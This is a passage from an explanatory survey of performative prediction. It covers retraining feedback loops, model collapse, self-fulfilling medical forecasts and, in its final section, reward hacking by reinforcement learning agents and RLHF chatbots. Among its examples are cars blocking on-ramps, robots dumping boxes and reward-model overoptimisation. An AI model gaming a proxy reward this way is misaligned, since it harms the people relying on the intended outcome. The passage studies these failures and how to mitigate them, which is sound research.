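Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows strong feedback but assumes more about the form it takes. In his main example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Average watch time for video x is

a·f\*(x) + b·f(x),

where f(x) is the platform's current prediction and f\*(x) is a "stable signal", such as the video's quality, that the model doesn't affect. The numbers a and b measure the strength of the signal and of the feedback.

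Retraining on squared loss replaces f with a·f\* + b·f. If b is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit unless they start at a stable point. Hardt's remedy is regularization, a standard technique that adds a penalty of λf(x)² to the loss to keep predictions small. Retraining then gives (a·f\* + b·f)/(1 + λ), which converges if |b| is below 1 + λ. The limit is a·f\*/(1 + λ − b), so the videos end up ranked by quality even if the feedback is much stronger than the signal.

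Suppose a = 1 and b = 3, and let q be a video's quality, with quality and watch time both measured relative to the average video. Without a penalty, retraining moves the predictions from zero to q, 4q, 13q and 40q. With λ = 5, they go from zero to 0.17q, 0.25q and 0.29q and settle at q/3. These predictions rank the videos correctly but are far from the actual watch times, because deploying q/3 produces a watch time of q + 3(q/3) = 2q. Hardt therefore claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the signal, meaning the ranking, and not its size.

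The penalty also changes which model is stable. Without it, the stable model in this example is −q/2, since q + 3(−q/2) = −q/2. That model predicts watch time perfectly but ranks the worst videos first. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularization to force convergence may eliminate meaningful equilibria, but in this example viewers would be better off without the equilibrium it eliminates.

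If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proved that for any positive feedback, the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the signal unless they start exactly opposite to it. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal by at most b/(a + b). If clicks depend 90 percent on a video's position (b = 0.9) and 10 percent on its quality (a = 0.1), this bound is 0.9.

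The ranking is only guaranteed to match quality if feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt's formula for uneven feedback divides each video's signal by 1 + λ − b(x), where b(x) is the strength of its feedback, so videos that benefit more from prominence get inflated predictions. With λ = 5, a video of quality 1 and feedback 3 settles at 0.33, above a video of quality 1.5 and feedback 1, which settles at 0.30. Sensational videos might well gain more from prominence than dull but useful ones, and retraining would then favour them permanently.

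### Language models trained on model-written text

Developers train language models largely on web text, a growing share of which comes from earlier language models. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the decline in performance when new models learn from the output of older ones. Using a statistical model of language, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that collapse is unavoidable if each generation learns only from the previous generation's text. The rare words and constructions in the tails of the original distribution then disappear.

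The tails of the distribution disappear first because each generation learns from a finite sample. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 10,000 of the phrases in human writing, and a model generates 10,000 phrases to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that the phrase never appears among them. If it doesn't, a successor that gives unseen phrases no probability will never produce it, and neither will any later model in the chain. Each generation loses other rare phrases in the same way.

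The early work on collapse thus studied a loop with no stable signal from outside. Seddik and colleagues found that mixing in real data can prevent collapse, provided the amount of model-written text stays below a certain maximum. Hardt describes the same loop with the sampling errors left out. Let P\* be the distribution of human text, P_t the model's distribution after t rounds, and g the share of the next training set that the latest model wrote. A perfectly fitted model reproduces the distribution of its training data, so

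P_{t+1} = (1 − g)P\* + gP_t.

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by g. Even if models write 90 percent of the training data, the gap falls by a tenth every round. The gap still shrinks towards zero if the share of human text dwindles towards zero, as long as the human shares from all the rounds add up to infinity. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are not.

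If g is 1, the model stays the same under Hardt's equation, whereas Seddik and colleagues found collapse. The two results are compatible because collapse comes from sampling errors, which Hardt's equation omits. Fresh human text also helps with these errors because it can reintroduce lost phrases.

Developers can also avoid collapse by keeping old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares training on model output that replaces the real data with training on a growing pool of the original data and model output. Accumulating data prevented collapse in experiments with language models, molecule generators and image models, and in a mathematical analysis of linear regression. "Collapse" here means that error on test data grows without limit, which is one of at least four phenomena the paper identifies under that name. Accumulation helps because the original data stays in the pool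 and each new batch of generated data is a smaller share of the total, so its errors count for less.

However, a model that started out wrong improves slowly if the pool keeps everything. Hardt calculates that if each round adds r units of human text and m units of model-written text, the gap after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−r/(r + m)). If a tenth of each addition is human text, the number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. If each training set instead contains only fresh human text and the latest model's output, in the same proportions, the gap halves in seven rounds.

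All of these remedies rely on a supply of text that the models have not influenced. Hardt treats P\* as fixed, but people who read and edit model-written text every day may start to write like it. New human text would then carry some of the model's influence, and retraining would bring the model closer to a target it had helped to move.

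## Is a stable or optimal model a good one for the people it affects?

Perdomo and colleagues originally favoured stable models because such a model's forecasts fit the outcomes that follow from acting on them, and because developers can stop retraining it. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest performative risk. Both arguments are about the loss, which in most of the examples so far has measured how well a model fits its data. Neither definition includes whether pupils graduate or patients survive, so a model can meet both and still leave people worse off.

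### What the optimal model gains by exaggerating

In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model's forecasts are correct, while the optimal model's are off by nearly seven percentage points. To see how a wrong forecast can have the lower risk, let p be the actual chance of heads and f the forecast. The average squared loss is then

E[(Y − f)²] = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the outcome's own randomness, which no forecast can remove. It is largest, at 0.25, when heads and tails are equally likely, and it is zero when the outcome is certain. The term (f − p)² is the forecast's error. Type −1 is the mirror image of type +1, so these figures hold for both:

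| Model | Outcome's randomness | Forecast's error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

In ordinary supervised learning, the randomness is fixed, so a developer can only reduce the error. Here, the forecast affects both. Starting from the stable model, raising the forecast for type +1 by one percentage point (and lowering it equally for type −1) adds only 0.00006 to the error, because the error is squared. It also reduces the randomness by 0.001, because it makes the more likely outcome for each type even more likely. Exaggerating the forecast further keeps lowering the total until the forecast reaches the optimal model's 83.3 percent.

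Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering leads to the same conclusion. On the tosses that the stable model produces, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than the stable model's. Deploying the optimal model changes the tosses, which lowers its loss by 0.0111, so its whole advantage comes from steering.

Suppose that heads means graduating from school, and that the two types are pupils from richer and poorer families. Under even forecasts, 70 percent of the richer pupils and 30 percent of the poorer ones graduate. Under the stable model, the figures are 75 and 25 percent, and under the optimal model, 76.7 and 23.3 percent. Half of all pupils graduate in every case, and the optimal model scores best because it makes graduation depend more on family background.

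*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off for yes-or-no outcomes that respond in proportion to the forecast. In one example, a company estimates how often its drug works, and the placebo effect makes a confident estimate partly self-fulfilling. Suppose the drug would cure 60 percent of patients without a forecast, and announcing a rate moves the actual rate 30 percent of the way towards it. An announcement of 60 percent would come true. But by the paper's formula, the company minimizes its performative risk by announcing 67.5 percent, and the drug then cures 62.25 percent.

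Tsoy and colleagues point out that the extra cures are welcome, but the exaggeration makes it harder to find the best drug on the market. For a drug that would otherwise cure 40 percent of patients, the best-scoring announcement under the same formula is 32.5 percent, which lowers the actual rate to 37.75 percent. If the announcement pulls the actual rate at least halfway toward the announced one, the best-scoring announcement is either 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer to the drug's original rate. At exactly half, the company would announce a cure rate of 0 percent for the weaker drug, which would lower its actual rate to 20 percent.

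The results are more mixed under negative feedback. Tsoy and colleagues also consider an app that forecasts which of two roads will be less busy. If drivers respond weakly, minimizing performative risk disturbs traffic less in the long run than repeating the last observed rate. If they respond strongly and the app updates faster than they can adapt, the loss-minimizing forecasts send traffic back and forth between the roads. These forecasts have low loss because the app can easily predict the effect of its last forecast. The results assume a linear response whose strength the forecaster knows.

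### Stable models that score badly, and perfect scores that mean little

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that this bound can be as large as the whole range of allowed models. They constructed a problem whose only stable model has the highest performative risk of any allowed model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

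A coin with μ = 0 and ε = 0.8 has the same structure. It is fair unless a forecast tilts it, and the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.6θ². The only stable model is θ = 0, which forecasts even odds and has the highest risk of any model. If a developer starts with θ = 0.5, which forecasts heads with certainty for type +1, then type +1 lands heads 90 percent of the time and the risk is 0.10. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the risk rises to 0.154, then to 0.189, and eventually approaches 0.25.

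Retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1, but Miller and colleagues showed by example that it can converge to the worst model whenever this number is above ½. They also proved that the performative risk is convex if the number is below ½ and the distribution map meets an extra condition on how it blends the effects of different models. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, and a developer can find the optimum by gradually improving on past deployments.

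"Worst" here refers only to the loss. If heads again means graduating, the stable model gives both groups of pupils a 50 percent chance of graduating, while the lowest-risk model gives one group a 90 percent chance and the other a 10 percent chance.

Perdomo reached a similar result for forecasts that agree with the outcomes they cause. In his example, a forecast p of up to ½ gives an event a probability of p + 0.01, and any higher forecast gives it a probability of p − 0.01. No single forecast matches the probability it produces, but a random mixture of ½ and a number just above it is right on average. Perdomo proved that forecasts which pass a suitable set of checks for this kind of average accuracy are also performatively stable. Yet this mixture has a loss of about ¼, the highest possible in the example, and a forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of about 0.01.

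Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them. The example also shows why the loss can't be used to decide which way to steer them. If the event is catching a disease, a forecast of 0 leaves 1 percent of people ill and a forecast of 1 leaves 99 percent ill, but both have the same performative risk.

A model's score can also improve because the people it serves badly leave. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, describe two groups of users whose correct values are 1 and 0. The first group starts with 70 percent of the users. Retraining on squared loss sets the model to the average, 0.7, which fits the larger group better. Some of the smaller group leave, the average rises, and the process repeats until the model is 1 and only the larger group remains. The loss is then zero, so the model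 is stable, and it is also optimal when judged by its long-run loss. A model fixed at 0.5 would have served both groups equally and kept all the users, with a loss of 0.25.

In another of their examples, nobody leaves, but one group has the resources to change its features and the other has very few. Applicants are qualified if their original score is at least 0.5. Retraining raises the passing score to 0.625 to offset manipulation. Every qualified member of the better-resourced group can reach that score and no unqualified member can, so the model classifies that group perfectly. In the other group, it rejects qualified applicants who cannot raise their scores enough, and its accuracy is 88 percent.

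### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals often use forecasts to decide whom to treat, so a forecast can cause the outcome that later seems to confirm it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to limit it to those likely to live longest. It trains a model on its own records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds the treatment from the patients it would help and gives it to those it doesn't.

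Suppose that of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment, and that of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without. The new rule then leads to 20 more deaths within six months.

Medical researchers often judge such models by discrimination, the ability to distinguish patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after deployment, because all the extra deaths are among patients with poor forecasts.

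Checking calibration, the agreement between forecasts and observed rates, would at least show that survival had changed, but not whether the model had helped or harmed patients. The model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20 percent survived. The forecasts would have been just as wrong if the model had prompted better care and 60 percent had survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed any group's outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same or it changed only where it has no effect.

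Retraining would remove even this warning. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose forecast is above 50 percent. A model fitted to the new records forecasts 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumours. The hospital keeps withholding treatment from these patients and 20 percent of them survive, so the model is calibrated and performatively stable. Its squared loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for correct forecasts when everyone received treatment, because the deaths have become more predictable. No other forecasts have a lower loss under this treatment rule, so the model is also performatively optimal.

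With a cutoff of 30 percent, there would be two stable models. One forecasts 40 percent for fast-growing tumours, which keeps the treatment going, and the other forecasts 20 percent, which ends it. Both forecasts come true. Anyone who chose the model with the lower performative risk would pick the one with more deaths.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a similar case, in which a rule denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If the model puts patients with stem-cell transplants below that line, their survival may worsen because they no longer get the machine. Later improvements in ECMO might make it worthwhile for them, but the hospital would not find out. A forecast can keep doctors from learning whether a treatment works even if it doesn't change who dies. *The self-fulfilling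 prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, and the record then can't show whether the treatment would have worked.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help with the retrained radiotherapy model if such patients exist, but a hospital that follows its model strictly will have few of them.

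van Amsterdam and colleagues also worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so a wider or narrower gap between the groups shows whether that group did better or worse.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
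|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A hospital that begins treating high-risk patients successfully should therefore expect its model's AUC to fall, and might withdraw a useful model as a result. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects. The simulations used no patient data, so they show that such models can arise under ordinary conditions, but not how often hospitals use them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. The researchers would rather give randomly selected caregivers access to the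 model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### Putting welfare into the loss

One reply is that these examples use the wrong loss, since performative risk is defined for any loss, including one that counts deaths. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts squared error with the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. This second loss rewards good outcomes regardless of the forecast's accuracy. If y is survival, the optimal radiotherapy model would get patients with fast-growing tumours treated.

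This repairs optimality but not stability, which compares models on fixed data. On such data, 1 − y is the same for every model, so if it is the whole loss, every model is stable and retraining has nothing to improve. Adding 1 − y to squared error does not change which models are stable. The welfare term has an effect only if the developer estimates what would happen under models that nobody has deployed.

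Some welfare terms, such as a penalty on the difference between two groups' losses, do depend on the model even when the data are fixed. Jin and colleagues found that common versions of this penalty, and methods that give more weight to the worst-served people, can stop retraining from converging. They designed alternatives that reduce unfairness and still let retraining converge, under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining.

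Training a model to minimise a welfare loss can also distort its forecasts. The radiotherapy hospital treats only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 50 percent. To get patients with fast-growing tumours treated, the model has to forecast a chance above 50 percent for them, although only 40 percent will survive. A doctor or patient who relied on that forecast for any other decision would be misled.

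### Separating the forecast from the decision

Kim and Perdomo avoid this conflict by forecasting the outcome of each available decision. They assume that a decision ŷ about a person with features x affects that person's outcome but not the features. The true chance of the outcome is p\*(x, ŷ), and the developer learns an approximation p̃(x, ŷ). For any loss function, the institution then uses p̃ to pick the decision with the lowest expected loss.

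For the radiotherapy hospital, p̃ has four entries. Survival is 60 percent for slow-growing tumours with or without treatment, and for fast-growing tumours it is 40 percent with treatment and 20 percent without. If only survival matters, the hospital should treat patients with fast-growing tumours, and treating the others makes no difference. If the side effects count as much as a tenth of a death, it should treat only patients with fast-growing tumours. If they count as much as three tenths, it should treat nobody. The hospital can change its objective without retraining the model or distorting its forecasts.

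Kim and Perdomo call a predictor p̃ a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss in a chosen collection, the decisions it recommends do nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen set of alternatives. One loss may reward an outcome that another penalizes. Kim and Perdomo proved that an omnipredictor can be fairly simple even when the true p\* is too complicated to learn.

Their method starts with a rough p̃ and searches for a loss and a decision rule for which the average loss predicted by p̃ differs from the actual average by more than some tolerance η. It corrects p̃ for that pair and searches again, including among the rules that are now best according to p̃. The number of corrections grows at most in proportion to 1/η². An ordinary statistical fit can fail at this task. Suppose a treatment raises one type of patient's chance of recovery from 30 to 70 percent and lowers another type's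 from 70 to 30. A model that adds a separate effect for patient type and for treatment will estimate both effects as zero and forecast 50 percent for everyone.

The learning algorithm needs data from randomly assigned decisions, and a hospital can't always withhold treatment at random. The framework also leaves out applicants who change their features to influence a bank's decision. It doesn't fit a navigation app either, because p\* depends only on the decision about one person, while a driver's journey time depends on where the app sends everyone else. An omnipredictor makes the choice of objective explicit, but someone still has to make that choice, and the omnipredictor would work as well for a lender maximizing its profit from late fees as for one reducing defaults.

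### Stability as a safeguard

The best argument for stability is that it limits exaggeration, because a developer who aims for it can't gain from an inaccurate forecast that makes outcomes easier to predict. In the example where announcing a cure rate moves a drug's actual rate halfway towards the announced one, minimizing performative risk leads the company to declare the weaker drug useless. The stable forecast is 40 percent, which is the drug's cure rate on its own. Some scoring rules are also designed to discourage steering, by changing the reward.

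Convergence also protects people from feedback loops that never settle, such as forecasts that keep shifting traffic from one road to another or watch-time predictions that grow without limit. A model that keeps changing is hard to plan around and hard to audit before it is replaced.

Stability is still not a suitable goal, because the radiotherapy model that leads to 20 additional deaths is also stable. Stability works better as a requirement for forecasts than as a way to make decisions. The hospital could require forecasts to match what happens under its current treatment rule, and choose the rule by comparing how many patients survive under each alternative.

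## What goes wrong when a reinforcement learning agent changes the states it is judged on?

Retraining fits a forecasting model as though the model had no effect on the world. Reinforcement learning does account for such effects, because an agent is rewarded or penalized for whatever its actions lead to, even many steps later. If a warehouse robot blocks an aisle, it loses the reward it would have earned by driving down that aisle afterwards. An agent's score already includes the changes it makes to its surroundings, so one might expect those changes to pose no special problem.

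The reward has to be right in the states where the agent ends up. Designers rarely know the true reward for every state. They write a formula that suits the behaviour they have seen, or fit a reward model to people's ratings of that behaviour. Either way, they have checked the reward only on states that some earlier policy visited. Training then produces a new policy, which visits other states.

A policy's occupancy measure, μ_π(s, a), records how often the policy π is in state s and takes action a. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ per step, and the shares add up to 1. The policy's return is its average reward over these visits:

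J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a).

A reward model's test error is also an average over visits, but the visits are those of whichever policy supplied the data. The bank's test on last year's loans likewise used data from a different policy.

### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret. The paper defines regret as the gap between the policy's true return and the best possible return, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so it ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

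Suppose a robot has to move boxes to a loading bay (the numbers here are invented). A box on the bay is worth 1, a box left on the floor 0.5, and a box dropped down the waste chute 0. Of 1,000 scenes recorded under human operators, 600 show a box on the bay, 399 show one on the floor, and 1 shows one in the chute. The reward model scores the bay and the floor perfectly but gives the chute a 2, perhaps because the room looks tidy afterwards. Its average error on these scenes is 2/1,000, or 0.002. A robot that maximizes this reward model drops every box down the chute. The robot's regret is 1, and the reward model's average error on the scenes the robot produces is 2, a thousand times its error on the recorded scenes.

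Any reward model with an average test error below 0.001 would have kept the robot away from the chute. For the chute to score as high as the bay, the errors on those two states must add up to at least 1. That error adds least to the average when it is all on the rare state, and even then it adds 0.001.

Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this guarantee. If the training distribution D includes every combination of state and action, then a low enough error keeps regret below any chosen limit L. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition on the error ε, which in terms of the average return J is

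ε < (1/√2) × (range of J / range of R) × (min D) × L.

Each range is the highest possible value minus the lowest. Error is measured as a fraction of the range of R, and min D is the probability of the rarest combination. For the robot, with L = 1, the condition is ε < 0.0007, close to the exact figure of 0.001.

The factor min D makes the guarantee hard to meet. With a million combinations of state and action, the rarest can make up at most a millionth of the data, so the error must be below one in a million. Developers normally decide in advance what error, ε, they will accept. Fluri and colleagues showed that a training distribution is then unsafe if some bad policy stays entirely within states and actions whose total probability is below ε, because a reward model can be badly wrong about everything that policy does and still keep its error within the accepted limit.

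More varied data may not help. A chatbot can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as Lukas Fluri's example of replacing every space with a cat emoji. If there are a thousand such styles, at least one makes up no more than 0.1 percent of any dataset, so accepting an error of 1 percent cannot rule out a reward model that favours that style. Fluri and colleagues also worked out exactly which distributions are safe in small problems, but the calculation requires the true reward, which the developers lack.

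When developers train chatbots on human ratings, they usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give each answer than the original was. With a penalty of λ per unit, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million times. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 1.4 higher than all the others, the trained chatbot gives it 55 percent of the time, even though the mistake adds little more than a millionth to the reward model's average error on the original model's answers.

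Fluri and colleagues proved that such failures remain possible under the KL penalty whenever every prompt has a bad answer that the original model is unlikely enough to give. Language models probably meet this condition, since they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers. But if the error is low enough, the penalized policy is guaranteed to beat the original one, unless the original was already the best policy under the penalty.

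These are all worst-case results, because a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case and leaves open how far error-regret mismatch explains real failures, such as jailbreak prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training.

### Keeping the agent where the reward works

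One response is to penalize the agent for visiting states where nobody has checked the reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base such a penalty on a new definition of reward hacking. A proxy is the reward that designers use in place of the true one. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was "unhackable" only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward, which is too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated over the states that some base policy visits and the actions it takes there. The base policy might be human driving, or a chatbot before it is trained on ratings. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

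The main example is a simulated motorway on which a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow of traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds coincide with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely, which raises the average, while the drivers stuck behind the blocking cars wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp for good, so the base policy's data contain almost nothing to show that average speed can rise while commutes get longer.

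Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy. Let t be the gain in true reward and p the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

t ≥ (1/r) × [p − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. To calculate it, one divides the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair by the base policy's share, subtracts 1, and averages the results over the new policy's visits. It is zero if the two policies behave identically.

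Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by half a standard deviation with a χ² of 0.36 has a guaranteed true gain of (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8, or 0.175 standard deviations. A policy that raises the proxy by a full standard deviation with a χ² of 4 has a bound of (1 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or −0.25, so it might be worse than the base policy. If a policy spends all its time on something the base policy does once in a thousand steps, χ² is 999, and the proxy would have to rise by 19 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The KL divergence in that case is only 6.9, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² as a penalty.

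Laidlaw and colleagues also object to the usual practice of penalizing changes in the agent's actions but not in the states it reaches. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a true improvement in general. Penalizing actions and penalizing states are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ when an agent holds long conversations or uses tools.

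The experiments covered five simulated tasks. In the chatbot task, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In a toy garden, the proxy rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered to it. Each figure below is the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
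|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent ended up worse than its base policy without a penalty and better than it with the occupancy penalty. In the glucose task, the penalty achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11 percent. The comparison also overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy couldn't measure.

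The bound applies only to policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does, since χ² is otherwise infinite. Suppose the human operators never used a conveyor belt that would have moved boxes faster. A correlation measured on their behaviour gives no evidence about whether the proxy is right about the belt, so the penalty keeps the robot off it. The agent can improve by changing how often it does familiar things, but not by doing anything new.

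Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the method more cautious. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula:

t ≥ r·p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

In the example with r = 0.8, p = 0.5 and χ² = 0.36, this version guarantees a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.175. The improvement comes from subtracting p² inside the second root. This is justified because the part of the shift in behaviour that raised the proxy cannot also count against the agent. For states the base policy never visits, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad, so this version doesn't let the agent explore either.

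On the same five tasks, the robust method achieved better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true returns. Part of the difference came from how the programs measured occupancy. Both train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, then infer the ratio of visits from its outputs. Liu and colleagues found that the original program trained this network too little, so agents still entered states that the base policy never visited. More training reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected none, but it may have missed them.

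The correlation r remains a problem for both methods because nobody can measure it without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the ones with the best worst-case return, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. But each value of r assumes a different set of possible rewards, so it is unclear which worst case matters. They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This version did better when the features were right, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward included other features.

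### Collecting ratings where the agent goes

The alternative is to let the agent reach new states and then ask people to rate what it does there. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can collect new ratings of the latest chatbot's answers and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works.

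They ran four rounds of training with a small language model of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, replaced the human raters. In each round, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most setups eight times with different random seeds.

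In the first round, the chatbot's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the original model passed about 200, even though the chatbot was still training to maximize its own reward model's score. By the fourth round, chatbots that restarted from the original model in each round kept positive gold scores at the same KL divergence. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every setup.

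The choice of data made a large difference. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest round or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well with the smaller reward models, though some combinations of the larger ones came close. Restarting the chatbot each round was the most reliable choice. Chatbots that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early overoptimization, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

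The example of the robot and the chute shows why old data matter. After the first round, the robot drops every box down the chute, and people rate those scenes 0. A reward model trained on all the data then predicts the right rating for all three places. If the developer keeps only the latest round, every scene shows the chute, so the new reward model has no data on how people rate a box on the bay.

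Wolf and colleagues point out that this cycle is a case of performative prediction. The predictive model is the reward model, with parameters φ, and D(φ) is the distribution of prompts and answers that results from optimizing a chatbot against it. A reward model is performatively stable if it fits the answers of the chatbot optimized against it.

The convergence theorem for retraining doesn't generally apply, however, because it assumes that the data changes only gradually with the model, and optimization amplifies small changes. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001. With that penalty, if two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores the first 0.001 higher, the best policy gives the first answer about 22,000 times as often as the second. If retraining reverses that difference, the first answer's share falls from 99.995 to 0.005 percent. A chatbot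 that stops training early won't swing that far, but nothing ensures that the swings stay small enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

A stable reward model may still be inaccurate. Retraining corrects the scores of states that the reward model overrates, because the agent goes there and people see the result, but it doesn't correct the scores of states that the agent avoids because they are underrated. Suppose a box on the unused conveyor belt is worth 1.5, but the reward model, which has never seen one there, scores it at 0.4. The robot puts every box on the bay, people confirm that this is worth 1, and retraining leaves the reward model unchanged. People would notice the mistake only if the robot sometimes tried the belt despite its low score.

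The experiment also scores answers with a gold model that stays fixed however many it scores, whereas people's preferences may change with what a chatbot shows them.

### When the policy changes the rules

In all these examples, each action has the same consequences whatever policy the designers deploy. The agent reaches new states, but more ratings can eventually cover them because the environment still responds to actions in the same way. A navigation service that clogs the back road it recommends is a harder case, because its policy changes how long the road takes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced a theory for such cases. One of its examples is a self-driving car, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave until the roads no longer match what its designers had in mind.

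In this theory, deploying a policy π produces a decision process M(π) with its own transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. Write V(π, π′) for the total discounted reward from following π in the environment that π′ produces. A policy π_PO is performatively optimal if

V(π_PO, π_PO) ≥ V(π, π) for every π,

and a policy π_PS is performatively stable if

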